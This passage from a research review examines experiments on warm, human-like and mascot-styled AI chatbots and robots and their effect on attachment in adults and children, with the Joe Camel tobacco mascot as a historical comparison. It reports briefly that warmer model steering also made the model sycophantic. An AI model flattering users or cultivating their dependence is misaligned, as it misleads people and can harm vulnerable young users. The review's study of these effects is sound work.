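| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
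| Liking it | 5.4 |
| Relying on it | 2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 |
| Finding it helpful | 0.2 (not significant) |

A relational style causes attachment in adults, at least by their own account. The effects are modest, but the way they change over time is more worrying. In the first conversation, the warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same period, sadness at parting rose faster among people who used the warm versions.

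Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they regard as a possible early sign of dependence. There was one additional case for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one. When they compared warm chatbots discussing personal matters with cold ones discussing politics, there was one additional case for every 11 people.

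The warm versions slightly improved people's mood after each conversation, but after a month they had no detectable effect on loneliness, anxiety, depression or general wellbeing. Letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations had little effect on most outcomes. Muse's memory may therefore do less than its manner to make people attached to it.

Self-reports of attachment can be unreliable, so the researchers added a behavioural test. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to their AI. Saying goodbye took extra time and earned no extra money, but 44% did it. The rate was highest for the moderately warm version, but some people with the coldest version also said goodbye. The average difference between warm and cold was not significant, so the behavioural evidence is weaker than the self-reports.

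The table may not show the effect of adding a friendly persona to an ordinary product, because the comparison is with chatbots that the researchers had made colder than normal. They estimate that the typical model released in 2025 would score about +0.3 on their scale, already close to the +0.5 at which most effects peaked. In separate tests, turning up the steering vector also made the model much more sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear), so flattery may explain part of the apparent effect of warmth.

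The trial could not measure whether warmth draws people in, because participants were paid for each week they completed. About 91% of those who started finished, and people using the warm versions were no more likely to finish than those using the cold ones.

### Voice and time spent

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive. People spent an average of 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging voice.

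Time spent with text and voice is hard to compare because speaking and typing take different amounts of time. Comparing the two voices is fairer, and people used the engaging one for about 36 seconds (11%) longer a day. This difference isn't purely an effect of sound, because the engaging version also chose different words. Most people stayed close to the five minutes the researchers had asked for, which left little room for a persona to lengthen conversations.

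The same trial shows how easily the effects of a chatbot's design can be confused with the effects of time spent using it. In the first version of their analysis, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that people assigned a voice chatbot were slightly less lonely and less dependent on it than people assigned a text chatbot, after adjusting for time spent. But the voice had changed how much time people spent, and adjusting for something the treatment changed can create or hide effects. The revised paper reports no significant effects of the type of chatbot people were assigned.

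Those who used the chatbot most ended up lonelier and more dependent, but the trial didn't assign them to use it more. Heavy use may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have kept talking. A court or regulator that cited this trial as proof that an expressive voice harms users would be relying on this correlation rather than on the trial's experimental results.

### When human-likeness puts people off

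In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, liking and attachment peaked at the moderately warm setting, not the warmest. The researchers compare this with the uncanny valley, the unease that people may feel at a robot that looks almost human. A company that wanted to keep its users would therefore have a reason to avoid the most effusive persona. A rule that banned only extreme displays of affection would not cover the version that people became most attached to.

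Culture may matter too. In the experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, Japanese participants trusted a chatbot less when it had the human-like presentation without the warm manner. They also saw it less as a friend and were less inclined to use AI again. Brazilians tended to respond to human-like features in the opposite way. These differences are tentative and need further research, because only about 100 people in each country used each version of the chatbot.

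The largest set of negative results comes from *COMPANIONSIM* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026), in which adults rated chatbot conversations that they had read but had not taken part in. The study used an AI model to write 2,240 conversations between a user and a chatbot. In most of them, the chatbot displayed a particular companion-like behaviour, such as validating the user's feelings, describing its own emotions or claiming to be in a romantic relationship with the user. In one group, 628 Americans each rated 15 randomly selected conversations. In the other, 3,646 people in the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria each rated ten.

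On average, companion-like behaviour made readers like the chatbot less and trust it less as a source of information. In the larger group, it also made the chatbot seem less human-like. The effects were small: the ratings that changed significantly fell by 0.03 to 0.13. Claiming a relationship with the user, for instance by calling them "my darling", lowered ratings most consistently. Readers also disliked chatbots that dismissed the user's feelings, and they liked and trusted a chatbot less when it pointed out that it was an AI.

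These results seem to contradict those of Kirk and colleagues, whose participants liked warm chatbots more. Anthis and colleagues suggest that users may enjoy human-like behaviour that outsiders find insincere or threatening. This is plausible, since an endearment meant for someone else can easily sound ridiculous. But Anthis and colleagues measured only outsiders' reactions, and the studies also differed in their chatbots, topics and the behaviours they tested, which could explain the conflicting results. To test the suggestion, researchers would have to ask users and outsiders to rate the same conversations.

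If the gap is real, it complicates the dispute over child safety. Parents, campaigners and journalists usually encounter an AI persona as outsiders, by reading a transcript or looking over someone's shoulder. They may truthfully say they find its affection off-putting and still underestimate how much its user likes it.

### Younger and older adults

Few experiments compare how younger and older adults respond to the same change in an AI system's design. The most relevant comparison is again from CompanionSim. In its American sample, the older half of readers rated companion-like chatbots lower for liking, human-likeness and trustworthiness as a source of information, while the younger half showed no significant effect. When Anthis and colleagues tested directly whether the effect changed with age, they reported a reliable change only for human-likeness. The difference between the two halves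 would fit the idea that young people mind companion-like chatbots less, but an effect that is significant in one group and not in the other may still be similar in both.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found a different pattern in an earlier study, in which 1,100 people in ten countries talked to the same chatbot for about four minutes. Middle-aged people found it the most human-like. In the published equation, ratings peak at about age 48 and are roughly half a point lower at age 20, on a five-point scale. Because everyone used the same chatbot, the study shows who tends to see a chatbot as human-like, but not whose opinion changes most when a company makes it more human-like.

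The pattern by age is different again for use. Before their trial began, Kirk and colleagues asked participants whether they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and a third had. The odds fell by about 2% with each year of age, so a 50-year-old had little more than half the odds of a 20-year-old. Young adults may be more likely to use AI this way because they respond more strongly to its manner, but they may also be more used to the technology or have more friends who do the same. The three results are inconsistent on whether human-like design works better on younger adults.

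### From adults to minors

Extending these trends below the age of 18 is unreliable. If extended to age 12, the curve from the ten-country study predicts that children find a chatbot less human-like than 20-year-olds do. The theory that people humanise what they don't understand gives some reason to expect the opposite, and data from adults can't show which is right. The participants in the study by Kadambi and colleagues were the closest in age to adolescents, averaging about 21, but university students who volunteer for an experiment poorly represent 14-year-olds using a phone alone.

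Experiments on adults also can't show whether these products appeal especially to minors, since the samples include no minors to compare. The trials do weaken the argument that people won't become attached as long as they know they are talking to a machine, because some participants became attached despite knowing this. There is no obvious reason why knowing it would protect a 15-year-old better.

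The null results on wellbeing apply least well to young people. Kirk and colleagues looked for changes in adults' mood and social lives over one month. Neugnot-Cerioli argues that adolescents are still learning from disagreement, embarrassment and rejection how to repair a friendship or change their minds, and that an agreeable chatbot may give them less practice. Such harm might take years to appear, and it would not appear in adults who had learned those skills before they used a chatbot.

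## Experiments on children and adolescents

Researchers have run fewer experiments on minors than on adults, and very few of the experiments on minors concern a character's looks. Most vary how a chatbot or robot talks, or what children learn about how it works. They are therefore better evidence about a relational style than about mascots such as Jolly.

### Adolescents' responses to a relational chatbot

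Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, tested a relational chatbot style on 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15, with an average age of 13. Each adolescent took part online with a parent, and 90% of the adolescents had used ChatGPT. All the adolescents and parents read two short conversations between a student and a chatbot, in random order. In both, the student was upset because classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project.

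The researchers generated the conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and matched them closely in length and advice. Both chatbots were supportive and encouraged the student to raise the problem with the group. The relational chatbot used the first person and claimed to have feelings. Its replies included "But I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime" and "I've got your back no matter what happens". The other chatbot, which the researchers call transparent, said that "AI doesn't experience feelings". It never called itself "I" and instead referred to what many students feel or what research shows.

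Of the 284 adolescents, 169 preferred the relational chatbot, 35 preferred the transparent one, 49 thought them equally good, and 31 wanted neither or were unsure. Kim and colleagues reported that 66.8% of adolescents preferred the relational style, but that figure excludes the last group. Across the whole sample, the share is about 60%.

Parents also preferred the relational chatbot, but by a much smaller margin than adolescents did. With the same exclusions, 53% of parents preferred it and 29% preferred the transparent one, compared with 67% and 14% of adolescents.

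It is unclear whether the parents were choosing a chatbot for their child or for themselves, because Kim and colleagues first describe them as choosing for their child but later describe everyone as choosing for their own life. If parents chose for themselves, the result is a rare direct comparison of adults' and adolescents' tastes, and it suggests that a relational style appeals more to adolescents than to adults. If they chose for their child, it may only show that parents are cautious. The parents' explanations fit the second reading better, because those who preferred the transparent chatbot often stressed that young people need to be reminded that AI has no real feelings.

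The adolescents also rated each chatbot after reading its conversation.

| Adolescents' average rating, from 1 to 5 | Relational | Transparent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 |
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 |
| Liking | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 |

The relational style made the most difference to closeness and human-likeness, and the least to trust. Adolescents trusted the transparent chatbot fairly well too.

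Kim and colleagues conclude that adolescents found the two chatbots similarly helpful, because the difference was not statistically significant. This is doubtful, since the difference was larger than the one for trust, which was significant. The researchers adjusted their comparisons for characteristics such as age, and the published averages and spreads imply that the difference in helpfulness would have been significant without that adjustment. Some adolescents may therefore have preferred the relational chatbot partly because they thought it gave better help, and not only because it seemed to care.

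The experiment also can't show which part of the relational style mattered. The transparent chatbot both disclosed its lack of feelings and spoke impersonally, so a warm chatbot that said it was a machine might have done as well as the relational one. The student's lines differed too, and in the relational conversation the student thanked the chatbot, which may have encouraged readers to think well of it.

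The biggest limitation is that the adolescents only read a conversation in which a chatbot comforted somebody else, so their ratings of closeness were guesses about how it would feel to use it. None of them had to decide whether to open an app, return to it the next day or tell it a secret. First impressions can also fade, as they did in the four-week trial on British adults.

People's ratings of a chatbot also depend on the conversation they read. The adults who rated conversations for CompanionSim liked companion-like chatbots slightly less than other chatbots, while most of these parents and adolescents preferred the relational one. Age can't fully explain the difference, because the parents were adults too. The relational chatbot in this study was comforting a child about a problem at school, and many adults may find that more appropriate than an AI using endearments with its user.

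### Adolescents who preferred the relational style

Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot tended to have worse family relationships and more anxiety and stress than those who preferred the transparent one. Kim and colleagues used questionnaires on which the average young person scores 50 and about two-thirds score between 40 and 60. The relational group averaged 46.6 for the quality of their family relationships, against 51.9 for the transparent group. The averages were 51.3 against 44.9 for anxiety and 55.8 against 51.6 for stress. The relational group also had worse friendships than adolescents who liked both chatbots equally. The results for social isolation were inconclusive, and those for depression showed no reliable difference.

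The researchers conclude that a relational style may especially appeal to vulnerable adolescents. Those who preferred it were more anxious than those who preferred the transparent chatbot, but they made up most of the sample and their average anxiety was close to normal. The difference arose because the 35 adolescents who preferred the transparent chatbot were unusually calm. Safeguards that covered only troubled teenagers would miss most of those who like a relational style.

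The study also can't show whether difficulties at home make adolescents want a caring chatbot. More than half of these adolescents had already used an AI companion app, and heavy use could have affected their relationships. Surveys that link vulnerability to emotional use of chatbots have the same problem. Neugnot-Cerioli's review also reports that relational AI attracts vulnerable teenagers, but it is not independent support because it cites work by Kim, who contributed to the review.

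Differences by age and sex were small. Boys rated the relational chatbot a little higher than girls did on every measure, and younger adolescents trusted it slightly more than older ones. Age had no detectable effect on how human-like it seemed. However, the study covered only the narrow range of ages 11 to 15, so it could not compare 11-year-olds with 17-year-olds.

### Telling children that a robot is a machine

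Experiments with robots come closer to real use because the children meet the machine. In *Transparency about a robot's lack of human psychological capacities* (2020), van Straten, Peter and colleagues had 144 Dutch children aged 8 and 9 each spend about 12 minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Nao mimed sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced, while an adult interrupted 14 times. For half the children, selected at random, the adult explained what the robot lacked, for instance that Nao had not made up the story and someone had put it into its computer beforehand. The other children heard unrelated remarks, such as one about dragons in fairy tales. Nao said the same things to every child.

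The explanations lowered Nao's average score on a five-point measure of human-likeness from 3.53 to 1.60. Some of the measure's questions closely resembled the explanations, so children may partly have been repeating what they had just heard. But the average on a second measure with different questions also fell, from 3.53 to 2.22. When children placed Nao on a nine-point line from human to machine, the explanations moved it only one point towards machine.

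Their feelings changed much less. Trust fell from 4.33 to 3.89, which is still high, and closeness hardly changed (3.89 against 3.75). A child can learn that a robot has no feelings and still like it almost as much as before. This weakens the idea that children become fond of machines only because they misunderstand them, and it suggests that disclaimers do little to prevent attachment.

A later experiment by the same group was more encouraging. In *Transparent robots* (2023), 276 children aged 8 to 10 met a robot. For some of them, the robot itself explained that it was a machine without human mental abilities. The explanation reduced both children's trust in the robot and their closeness to it, apparently by making it seem less human-like. Children may take such a statement more seriously when it comes from the robot, or the effect on closeness may have been too small to detect in the first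 experiment, which had fewer children.

The group also tested whether a robot could win children over by talking about itself. *On sharing and caring* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 293 children aged 7 to 10 met Nao in a science museum. The robot made personal disclosures to some children and gave others only facts about itself. Separately, the researchers varied whether it asked the child questions. The disclosures did not make children more likely to see the robot as a potential friend, and made them less likely to believe it could understand their feelings. Being asked questions increased their trust.

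These results complicate the case against a relational style, because an AI's talk about its own inner life, a typical feature of that style, did not increase friendship. Asking questions is a more ordinary kind of attention, and many useful products do it. *Child–Robot Relationship Formation*, a review of earlier research, also links a robot's responsiveness to children's trust and closeness. The effects of most other features on trust remained unclear.

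A robot's description can affect children's interest in it even when its looks stay the same. *The Minds That Matter* (Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi, 2025) reports three studies with a total of 287 American children aged 6 to 9. In the first, 95 children saw pictures of four Nao robots that differed only in colour. The researchers described one as able to think, one as able to feel emotions, one as having bodily feelings such as hunger, and one as having none of these abilities. The children rated how much they wanted to be friends with each robot on a scale from 0 to 3. Ratings averaged 1.2 for the robot with none of the abilities and between 2.2 and 2.4 for the others. The children thought the robot described as feeling emotions was the nicest.

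A company could therefore make an agent more attractive to children by describing it as caring, without giving it a cuter face. But the comparison exaggerates how much a mind appeals to children, because they were told that the mindless robot "cannot do any of the things that you can do", which also makes it sound useless. A better comparison would have been a robot that was good at games but had no thoughts or feelings.

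In the third study, the children preferred to trust a thinking robot over an emotional one on factual questions, but not in a social situation. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that children who built chatbots generally described confidence, transparency, rules and persona as working together to build trust. Middle school students trusted their chatbots more than the quality of the designs justified, while high school students were more discerning. The two groups had different lessons and schedules, so age may not explain the difference.

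Children may also be inclined to trust robots from the start. *Shall I Trust You?* (Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues, 2020) found that preschool and school-age children trusted a robot play partner about as much as a human one. In most of these experiments, an adult had introduced the robot or was in the room, which may have reassured the children. A child who downloads an agent alone would not have that reassurance.

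### Young children and a talking red panda

Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, introduced 23 children aged 5 and 6 to Fluffo, a chatbot in the form of an animated red panda with an expressive face. Campaigners worry about this kind of character. Fluffo greeted each child by name and supposedly lived in the nearby mountains. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and a researcher checked its replies before the children heard them. Each child made up stories with Fluffo alone and with a parent alone, for up to ten minutes each, and finally with both together.

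The researchers then asked yes-or-no questions about what Fluffo could do. Children gave it an average of 4.4 out of five for knowing and learning, 4.0 for seeing, hearing and other senses, 3.7 for imagination and 3.6 for emotions. They gave parents between 4.6 and 5.0. Children distinguished Fluffo from a person but still credited it with many mental abilities. Some of these answers were correct, since the system did take in what the children told it.

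Many children enjoyed their sessions with Fluffo. When asked which session they had liked best, 8 of 19 chose the one with Fluffo alone, 7 chose the one with Fluffo and a parent, and 4 chose the one with the parent alone. When they chose partners for another story, half of the 20 who answered wanted both Fluffo and a parent. Novelty may explain some of this enthusiasm, because only two of the children had used ChatGPT before.

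Children who saw Fluffo as more human-like did not reliably prefer it or take more turns in conversation with it. This counts against the theory that human-likeness is what makes a character engaging, though 23 children are too few to rule out a moderate link.

During the sessions, the children wore a cap that uses near-infrared light to track blood oxygen in the front of the brain, an indirect measure of brain activity. The main result was in the right dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, part of a region that helps people work out what others are thinking. Children who believed more strongly that Fluffo could see and hear had more activity there when they were alone with it (a correlation of 0.68) and less when a parent joined them (−0.66). Belief and activity were not linked when the children were with only a parent. Kim and colleagues suggest that the children with stronger beliefs worked harder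 to understand Fluffo, and that a parent's presence made Fluffo easier to understand.

That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The analysis included at most 18 children. The session with both partners always came last, so children may have become used to Fluffo by then. The two correlations are also partly dependent on each other, because the researchers measured activity in each session against the child's average across all three. A child above average in one session therefore had to be below average in another.

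They also found that children with more activity in this region during the session with Fluffo alone felt more scared at the end. But the children rated their mood only once, after all three sessions, and most were not scared at all. The researchers also checked several such links without correcting for the chance that one would appear by luck. More activity in this region is not a sign of either harm or attraction.

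The main problem with applying this study to the dispute over mascots is that every child met the same panda. Without a plainer version for comparison, nobody can tell whether the children would have thought or felt differently about a voice coming from a box, and a larger sample would not fix that.

### Cartoon characters in research on chatbots

Other researchers have given children chatbots in the form of animals and cartoons. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviews 35 studies from 2022 to 2025 in which people under 18 used chatbots based on large language models. It identifies four kinds of design feature that encourage children to treat a chatbot as human-like.

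| Design feature | Studies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like persona | 19 | A backstory, a gendered voice, use of "I" |
| Supportive companionship | 16 | Presenting itself as a friend, encouragement, humour |
| Help that adapts to the child | 14 | Questions that get harder, patience with a silent child |
| Non-human character | 10 | An emu, a penguin, a talking tree, a cartoon cat |

Many of the studies appear in more than one row. The third feature, patient help that adapts to the child, complicates the case for removing every human-like cue, because parents would want it from a good tutor.

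In 20 of the studies, children formed some kind of social relationship with the chatbot, treating it as a friend, teacher, playmate or even parent. In 12, they explained its failures in human terms, deciding, for instance, that a silent chatbot was tired or hungry. Another 12 described mixed social behaviour, which included being polite to the chatbot, feeling stupid beside it and, in one study, deliberately abusing it. In ten, children explored social limits by telling the chatbot secrets or asking about its favourite things. In eight, children knew that the chatbot was a program but still treated it as if it had thoughts and preferences, much as adults do.

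Most of the studies in the review observed what children did and didn't measure the effect of a design feature. Nineteen mixed qualitative and quantitative methods, 13 were purely qualitative and three were purely quantitative. The review's list of methods describes only five as experiments or comparisons. One of those compared children's misunderstandings with an AI and with a human partner, so it can't show what difference a persona or a cartoon makes. Most of the studies were short, and most of the chatbots were for learning.

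The review's claims about age also need care. Jayathilake and Ma report that romantic attachment and deliberate abuse appeared only among adolescents, but both results come from a single study of 13- to 17-year-olds, which could not show whether younger children behave the same way. Only about a fifth of the 35 studies reviewed included children under about seven.

Children treated non-human characters such as trees and emus as social beings, so Jayathilake and Ma conclude in their review that fluent conversation is enough to make a chatbot seem human-like, whatever it looks like. If they are right, replacing a mascot with a plain icon would do little to make the chatbot seem less human-like.

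The conclusion goes further than the evidence. Several of these characters had cartoon faces, rounded shapes or movements that matched their speech. The studies show that a character doesn't need to look human for children to treat it socially, but they don't show that it would work as well with no face or body. They also cover how children behaved once they were talking to the chatbot. Even if a mascot adds nothing at that stage, it could still lead a child to start talking.

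### The missing mascot experiment

No published experiment appears to have offered minors the same AI product with and without a mascot and recorded which version they chose or how much they used it. The critics' main claim about products such as Muse has therefore not been tested directly, and neither has the reply that a mascot makes no difference to children.

A recent experiment on adults shows some of what such a test would involve. In *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), some participants talked to an AI represented by an unnamed woman with a face and a voice, and others exchanged typed messages with a similar persona with neither. The experiment also had people choose between products. However, the face and voice came together, so their effects can't be separated. Everyone had to interact with the AI for at least five minutes, so time spent is a poor measure of how much people wanted to continue.

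A study of minors would need a product suitable for them, such as a homework helper, and separate groups of children, adolescents and adults. A first stage could test whether a mascot attracts users. Participants would see a page of four homework apps, like a page in an app store, and open whichever they liked. One of the four, the test product, would have a mascot for a randomly selected half of the participants and an abstract symbol for the rest. Its name, description, price and reviews would be the same for both halves.

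The study should use several mascots, since a result from one drawing might be due to its colour or its resemblance to a popular toy. Some participants should see a character that isn't cute, such as a realistic adult librarian. If the librarian attracted as many children as a round-faced fox, having a character would matter more than baby schema. Researchers could also label the app adults-only and record who tried to open it, without letting minors in. This would show whether an age label cancels a mascot's appeal or makes the app more tempting.

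A second stage could test whether the mascot keeps people using the product. Researchers should assign participants to a version at random, whatever they chose earlier, because those who picked the app for its mascot might be less interested in homework than those who picked the plain version, and might therefore give up sooner. Researchers should also separately vary whether the AI talks warmly or plainly. Over several weeks, they would record how often people returned and how many messages they sent, a measure that Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used with adults. Payment should not depend on use. The most telling measure might be how many people kept using the product after the study ended.

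The first stage alone would need a large sample. Suppose that 25% of minors choose the plain version of a product and 35% choose the version with a mascot. The study would need about 650 minors to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that effect. Showing selective appeal would take a much larger sample, because researchers would have to show that the mascot raises minors' choices more than adults'. If it raised adults' choices from 25% to 30%, they would need roughly 10,000 people, half of them minors, to detect the difference of 5 percentage points between the two gains. With 284 adolescents, the number in the study of relational chatbots, researchers could reliably detect a mascot's effect on that group only if it were about 15 percentage points or more.

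## Earlier adult products with cartoon characters

Companies used cartoon mascots to sell adult products long before AI agents existed. The best-documented case is Joe Camel, also called Old Joe, a cartoon camel in dark glasses that the American tobacco company R.J. Reynolds began using to advertise Camel cigarettes in 1988. Advertisements showed him playing pool in a tuxedo, performing in a blues band or sitting on a motorcycle in a leather jacket. Reynolds maintained that the campaign was for smokers aged 18 to 24, according to Reason's *Cowboys, Camels, and Kids*, a sceptical history of the affair. Critics replied that cartoons appeal to children, and Reynolds dropped the character in July 1997.

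Joe was a cartoon with a huge nose, adult clothes and adult hobbies. A teenager who wanted to seem older could admire him, but he wasn't cute. He had none of the baby schema that makes people want to look after something, so he is a better precedent for cartoon mascots in general than for a rosy-cheeked creature like Jolly.

### What young children knew and felt

In *Brand Logo Recognition by Children Aged 3 to 6 Years* (1991), Fischer, Schwartz and colleagues tested 229 children at ten preschools in Augusta and Atlanta. Each child was asked to match 22 logo cards, one at a time, to 12 pictures of products. Guessing would be right about 8% of the time. 51% of the children matched Old Joe, the Camel cartoon character, with a cigarette, and 92% matched the Disney Channel's logo with Mickey Mouse.

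Recognition of Joe Camel rose with age, from 30% at age 3 to 42% at 4, 73% at 5 and 91% at 6, according to Deseret News' *Camel logo recognized by kids of all ages* (1991). The famous claim that children knew Joe Camel as well as Mickey Mouse is based on only 23 6-year-olds, 21 of whom recognized Joe. Younger children knew Mickey far better than Joe.

The Joe Camel cartoon seems to have helped children remember the brand. Only 27% recognised Camel's older picture of a camel and pyramids, and 28% recognised the Marlboro man, the cowboy who advertised a rival brand. But children had also seen some of the pictures more often than others, and Joe was on billboards, T-shirts and posters at the time. Children from homes with a smoker recognised the cigarette logos no better than other children, so children had probably learned them from advertising outside the home.

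The Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, answered that recognising a character does not automatically lead to buying the product. The reply is fair, because the same children, who do not buy cars, recognised the logos of Chevrolet (54%) and Ford (53%) about as well as they recognised Joe.

Later research also found that children could recognise Joe without liking cigarettes. In *The relationship between cartoon trade character recognition and attitude toward product category*, Mizerski (1995) again tested children aged 3 to 6. Older children recognised the characters better and liked most of the products more, but they liked cigarettes less. Reason reports that 85% of the children had a negative attitude to cigarettes and that under 4% of the 6-year-olds had a positive one. Reynolds paid for this study, and Mizerski warned that the children may have given the answers they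 thought the adults wanted. But in *Young Children's Perceptions of Cigarette Brand Advertising Symbols*, Henke (1995) also found that children aged 3 to 8 disliked cigarettes, however many brand symbols they recognised.

These findings offer only limited reassurance about AI. The children gave their opinion of cigarettes, and a child can like Joe Camel while believing that smoking is disgusting. Parents and teachers tell small children that cigarettes are bad, but few adults say that about AI agents. An agent's mascot may therefore be more like the other characters in Mizerski's study, for which recognition and liking for the product rose together.

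### Camel's share of teenage smokers

*RJR Nabisco's cartoon camel promotes Camel cigarettes to children* (DiFranza, Richards and colleagues, 1991) compared high school students from five regions of the United States with adults aged 21 and over from Massachusetts. Among the students, 98% had seen Old Joe, the cartoon camel, before, compared with 72% of the adults, and 94% could name the brand, compared with 58% of the adults. The students also found the advertisements more appealing. The study reported that Camel's share of the under-age market had risen from 0.5% to 32.8%, with sales worth an estimated $476 million a year.

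The comparison is of limited use because, as Reason points out, the adults were about 40 on average. An advertisement that appeals to 20-year-olds will probably appeal more to 16-year-olds than to 40-year-olds, with or without a cartoon. A comparison group of 18- to 24-year-olds would have tested Reynolds's account much better. DiFranza had also written to a co-author before the research began that the paper was ready and "now all we need is some data", which suggests he expected a particular answer. Anti-smoking groups funded several of the 1991 studies, according to Education Week (1992), so both sides paid for research that supported their position.

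The sixtyfold rise is also doubtful. The 0.5% came from seven surveys in three states between 1976 and 1988, while the 32.8% came from the researchers' own survey of students in other places. Camel's popularity varied widely by region. *Comparison of the Cigarette Brand Preferences of Adult and Teenaged Smokers*, from the CDC, the American public health agency, found that in 1989 Camel was the second most popular brand among teenagers in the West, with 18%, while its national share was much lower. *Tobacco Use in America* and *Cigarette Brand Preference and Pro-Tobacco Advertising Among Middle and High School Students* (Perks, Armour and Agaku, 2018) give national figures from after the campaign.

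| Years | Young smokers surveyed | Camel's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–1988 | Under-age smokers in three states | 0.5% | DiFranza and colleagues |
| 1989 | National sample of teenagers | 8.1% | Reason |
| 1990 | Ninth-grade students in ten communities | 30% | CDC |
| 1990–1991 | High school students in five regions | 32.8% | DiFranza and colleagues |
| 1993 | National sample of teenagers | 13.3% | Reason |
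| 1999 | National sample aged 12 to 17 | 9.8% | *Tobacco Use in America* |
| 2012 | National sample of high school students | 17.8% | Perks and colleagues |
| 2016 | National sample of high school students | 13.3% | Perks and colleagues |

The rise from 8.1% in 1989 to 13.3% in 1993 is more trustworthy because both figures come from the same national survey. It is still large, and it excludes any change in the campaign's first year. US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) officials put the share at under 3% in 1987 and between 13% and 16% in 1993, according to the Los Angeles Times article *‘Joe Camel’ Ads Illegally Target Youths, FTC Says*. Reynolds told the newspaper that only 3.1% of teenage smokers chose Camel, far below every survey figure in the table from 1989 onwards.

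Camel's share may have risen until 1993 and then fallen back. *Changes in adolescent cigarette-brand preference, 1989 to 1996* found that it was about the same in 1996 as in 1989. Over those years Newport, a menthol brand without a cartoon mascot, doubled its share among white and Hispanic adolescents.

Comparing Camel with other brands also helps show whether Joe appealed selectively to minors. In 1993 Camel's share was 3.4 times as large among teenagers as among adults (13.3% against 3.9%). Marlboro used a cowboy, not a cartoon, but its share was still 2.6 times as large among teenagers (60% against 23.5%), and Newport's ratio was about the same. Teenagers concentrated on a few heavily advertised brands, while adults smoked a wider range. Heavy advertising and an attractive image may therefore explain much of Camel's popularity with teenagers, and the cartoon a smaller part.

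Camel also stayed popular with young smokers after the Joe Camel ads ended. In 2016 its share was 13.3% among high school smokers but only 8.0% in the whole cigarette market. The brand may not have needed a cartoon to attract young people, or Joe Camel may have given it a reputation that lasted after the ads ended. Market shares can't show which explanation is right, and Reynolds also changed its other advertising.

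### Brand choice and the decision to smoke

Switching from Marlboro to Camel leaves a teenager no worse off, so the more serious charge was that Joe Camel led teenagers to start smoking, or to continue when they would have stopped. The evidence for that was much weaker. Calfee (2000), in *The Historical Significance of Joe Camel*, concluded that the campaign had little or no effect on smoking beyond moving younger smokers between brands. According to *Reason*, teenage smoking declined during the campaign's first five years and rose only from 1993. That trend doesn't rule out an effect, because teenage smoking might have declined faster without the campaign, and there was no comparable country where the same cigarettes were sold without the character.

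In 1994 the FTC voted 3–2 against bringing a case over the Joe Camel campaign. The majority wrote that it might seem intuitive that the campaign led more children to smoke, but "the evidence to support that intuition is not there". In May 1997 the FTC voted 3–2 to bring a case. The FTC's *Complaint* (1997) alleged that the campaign "caused or was likely to have caused" minors to start or continue smoking, and that Camel had a larger share of smokers under 18 than of adult smokers.

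Two of the three commissioners who voted for the complaint had joined since 1994. Damaging internal company documents had also become public. A 1975 Reynolds memo, quoted in Reason, called for a bigger share of the "14-24 age group", whose members represented "tomorrow's cigarette business". The *Mangini report*, which used such documents to support a lawsuit against the company, argued that Reynolds had designed the campaign mainly to attract new smokers rather than to win them from other brands. But Azcuenaga dissented in *Statement of Commissioner Mary L. Azcuenaga in R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co*, arguing that the new material did not strengthen the case. Internal documents are good evidence of a company's motives, but they do little to show whether its advertising worked.

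No judge ever ruled on whether Joe Camel made children smoke, though the character is often remembered as a proven case. The FTC's trial began in November 1998, and two weeks later Reynolds and other manufacturers settled with 46 states, agreeing to stop using cartoon characters in tobacco advertising and packaging. The agency then dropped its case, having obtained most of what it wanted. Its *Order Dismissing Complaint* (1999) expressly made no decision on the merits, but the commissioners agreed with the judge that a link between advertising and youth smoking might be provable without a definitive, statistically significant study.

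### Cartoons on packages

Packaging experiments can isolate the effect of a cartoon character far better than market data can, because researchers can print two boxes that differ only in the character. Most of the relevant research is on food rather than products legally restricted to adults. *The Power of Packaging*, a review of food packaging aimed at children, found 13 studies of how cartoon characters affected children's attitudes and behaviour. In nine of them, the characters made children want or like the product more.

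Five of those nine studies covered younger children, mostly between 3 and 8. Some studies of older children found no such effect, including a computer-game experiment with 149 children aged 6 to 9. The appeal of a cartoon on a packet may therefore fade during primary school, which would support the prediction that mascots work best on the youngest children. But many characters on food packets are already famous, so part of the effect may be affection for a film or television programme, whereas Jolly had no such following when Meta introduced it.

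Adults have been harder to compare with children because researchers tend to ask them a different question. *The impact of a cartoon character on adults perceptions of Children's breakfast cereals* describes a well-controlled experiment in Mexico that randomly assigned adults to see a cereal box with or without a Minion, a character from a popular series of animated films. The researchers invented the brand so that nobody would already have an opinion of it. But they asked the adults whether the cereal was good to buy for children, not whether they wanted it themselves.

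Fischer and colleagues also cite research in which advertising affected children's preferences among products they were too young to use, such as lipstick and diet drinks. An adults-only label might therefore not stop a child from wanting a product. But wanting a product like lipstick doesn't show that a child would use an app every day.

### Horizon Worlds

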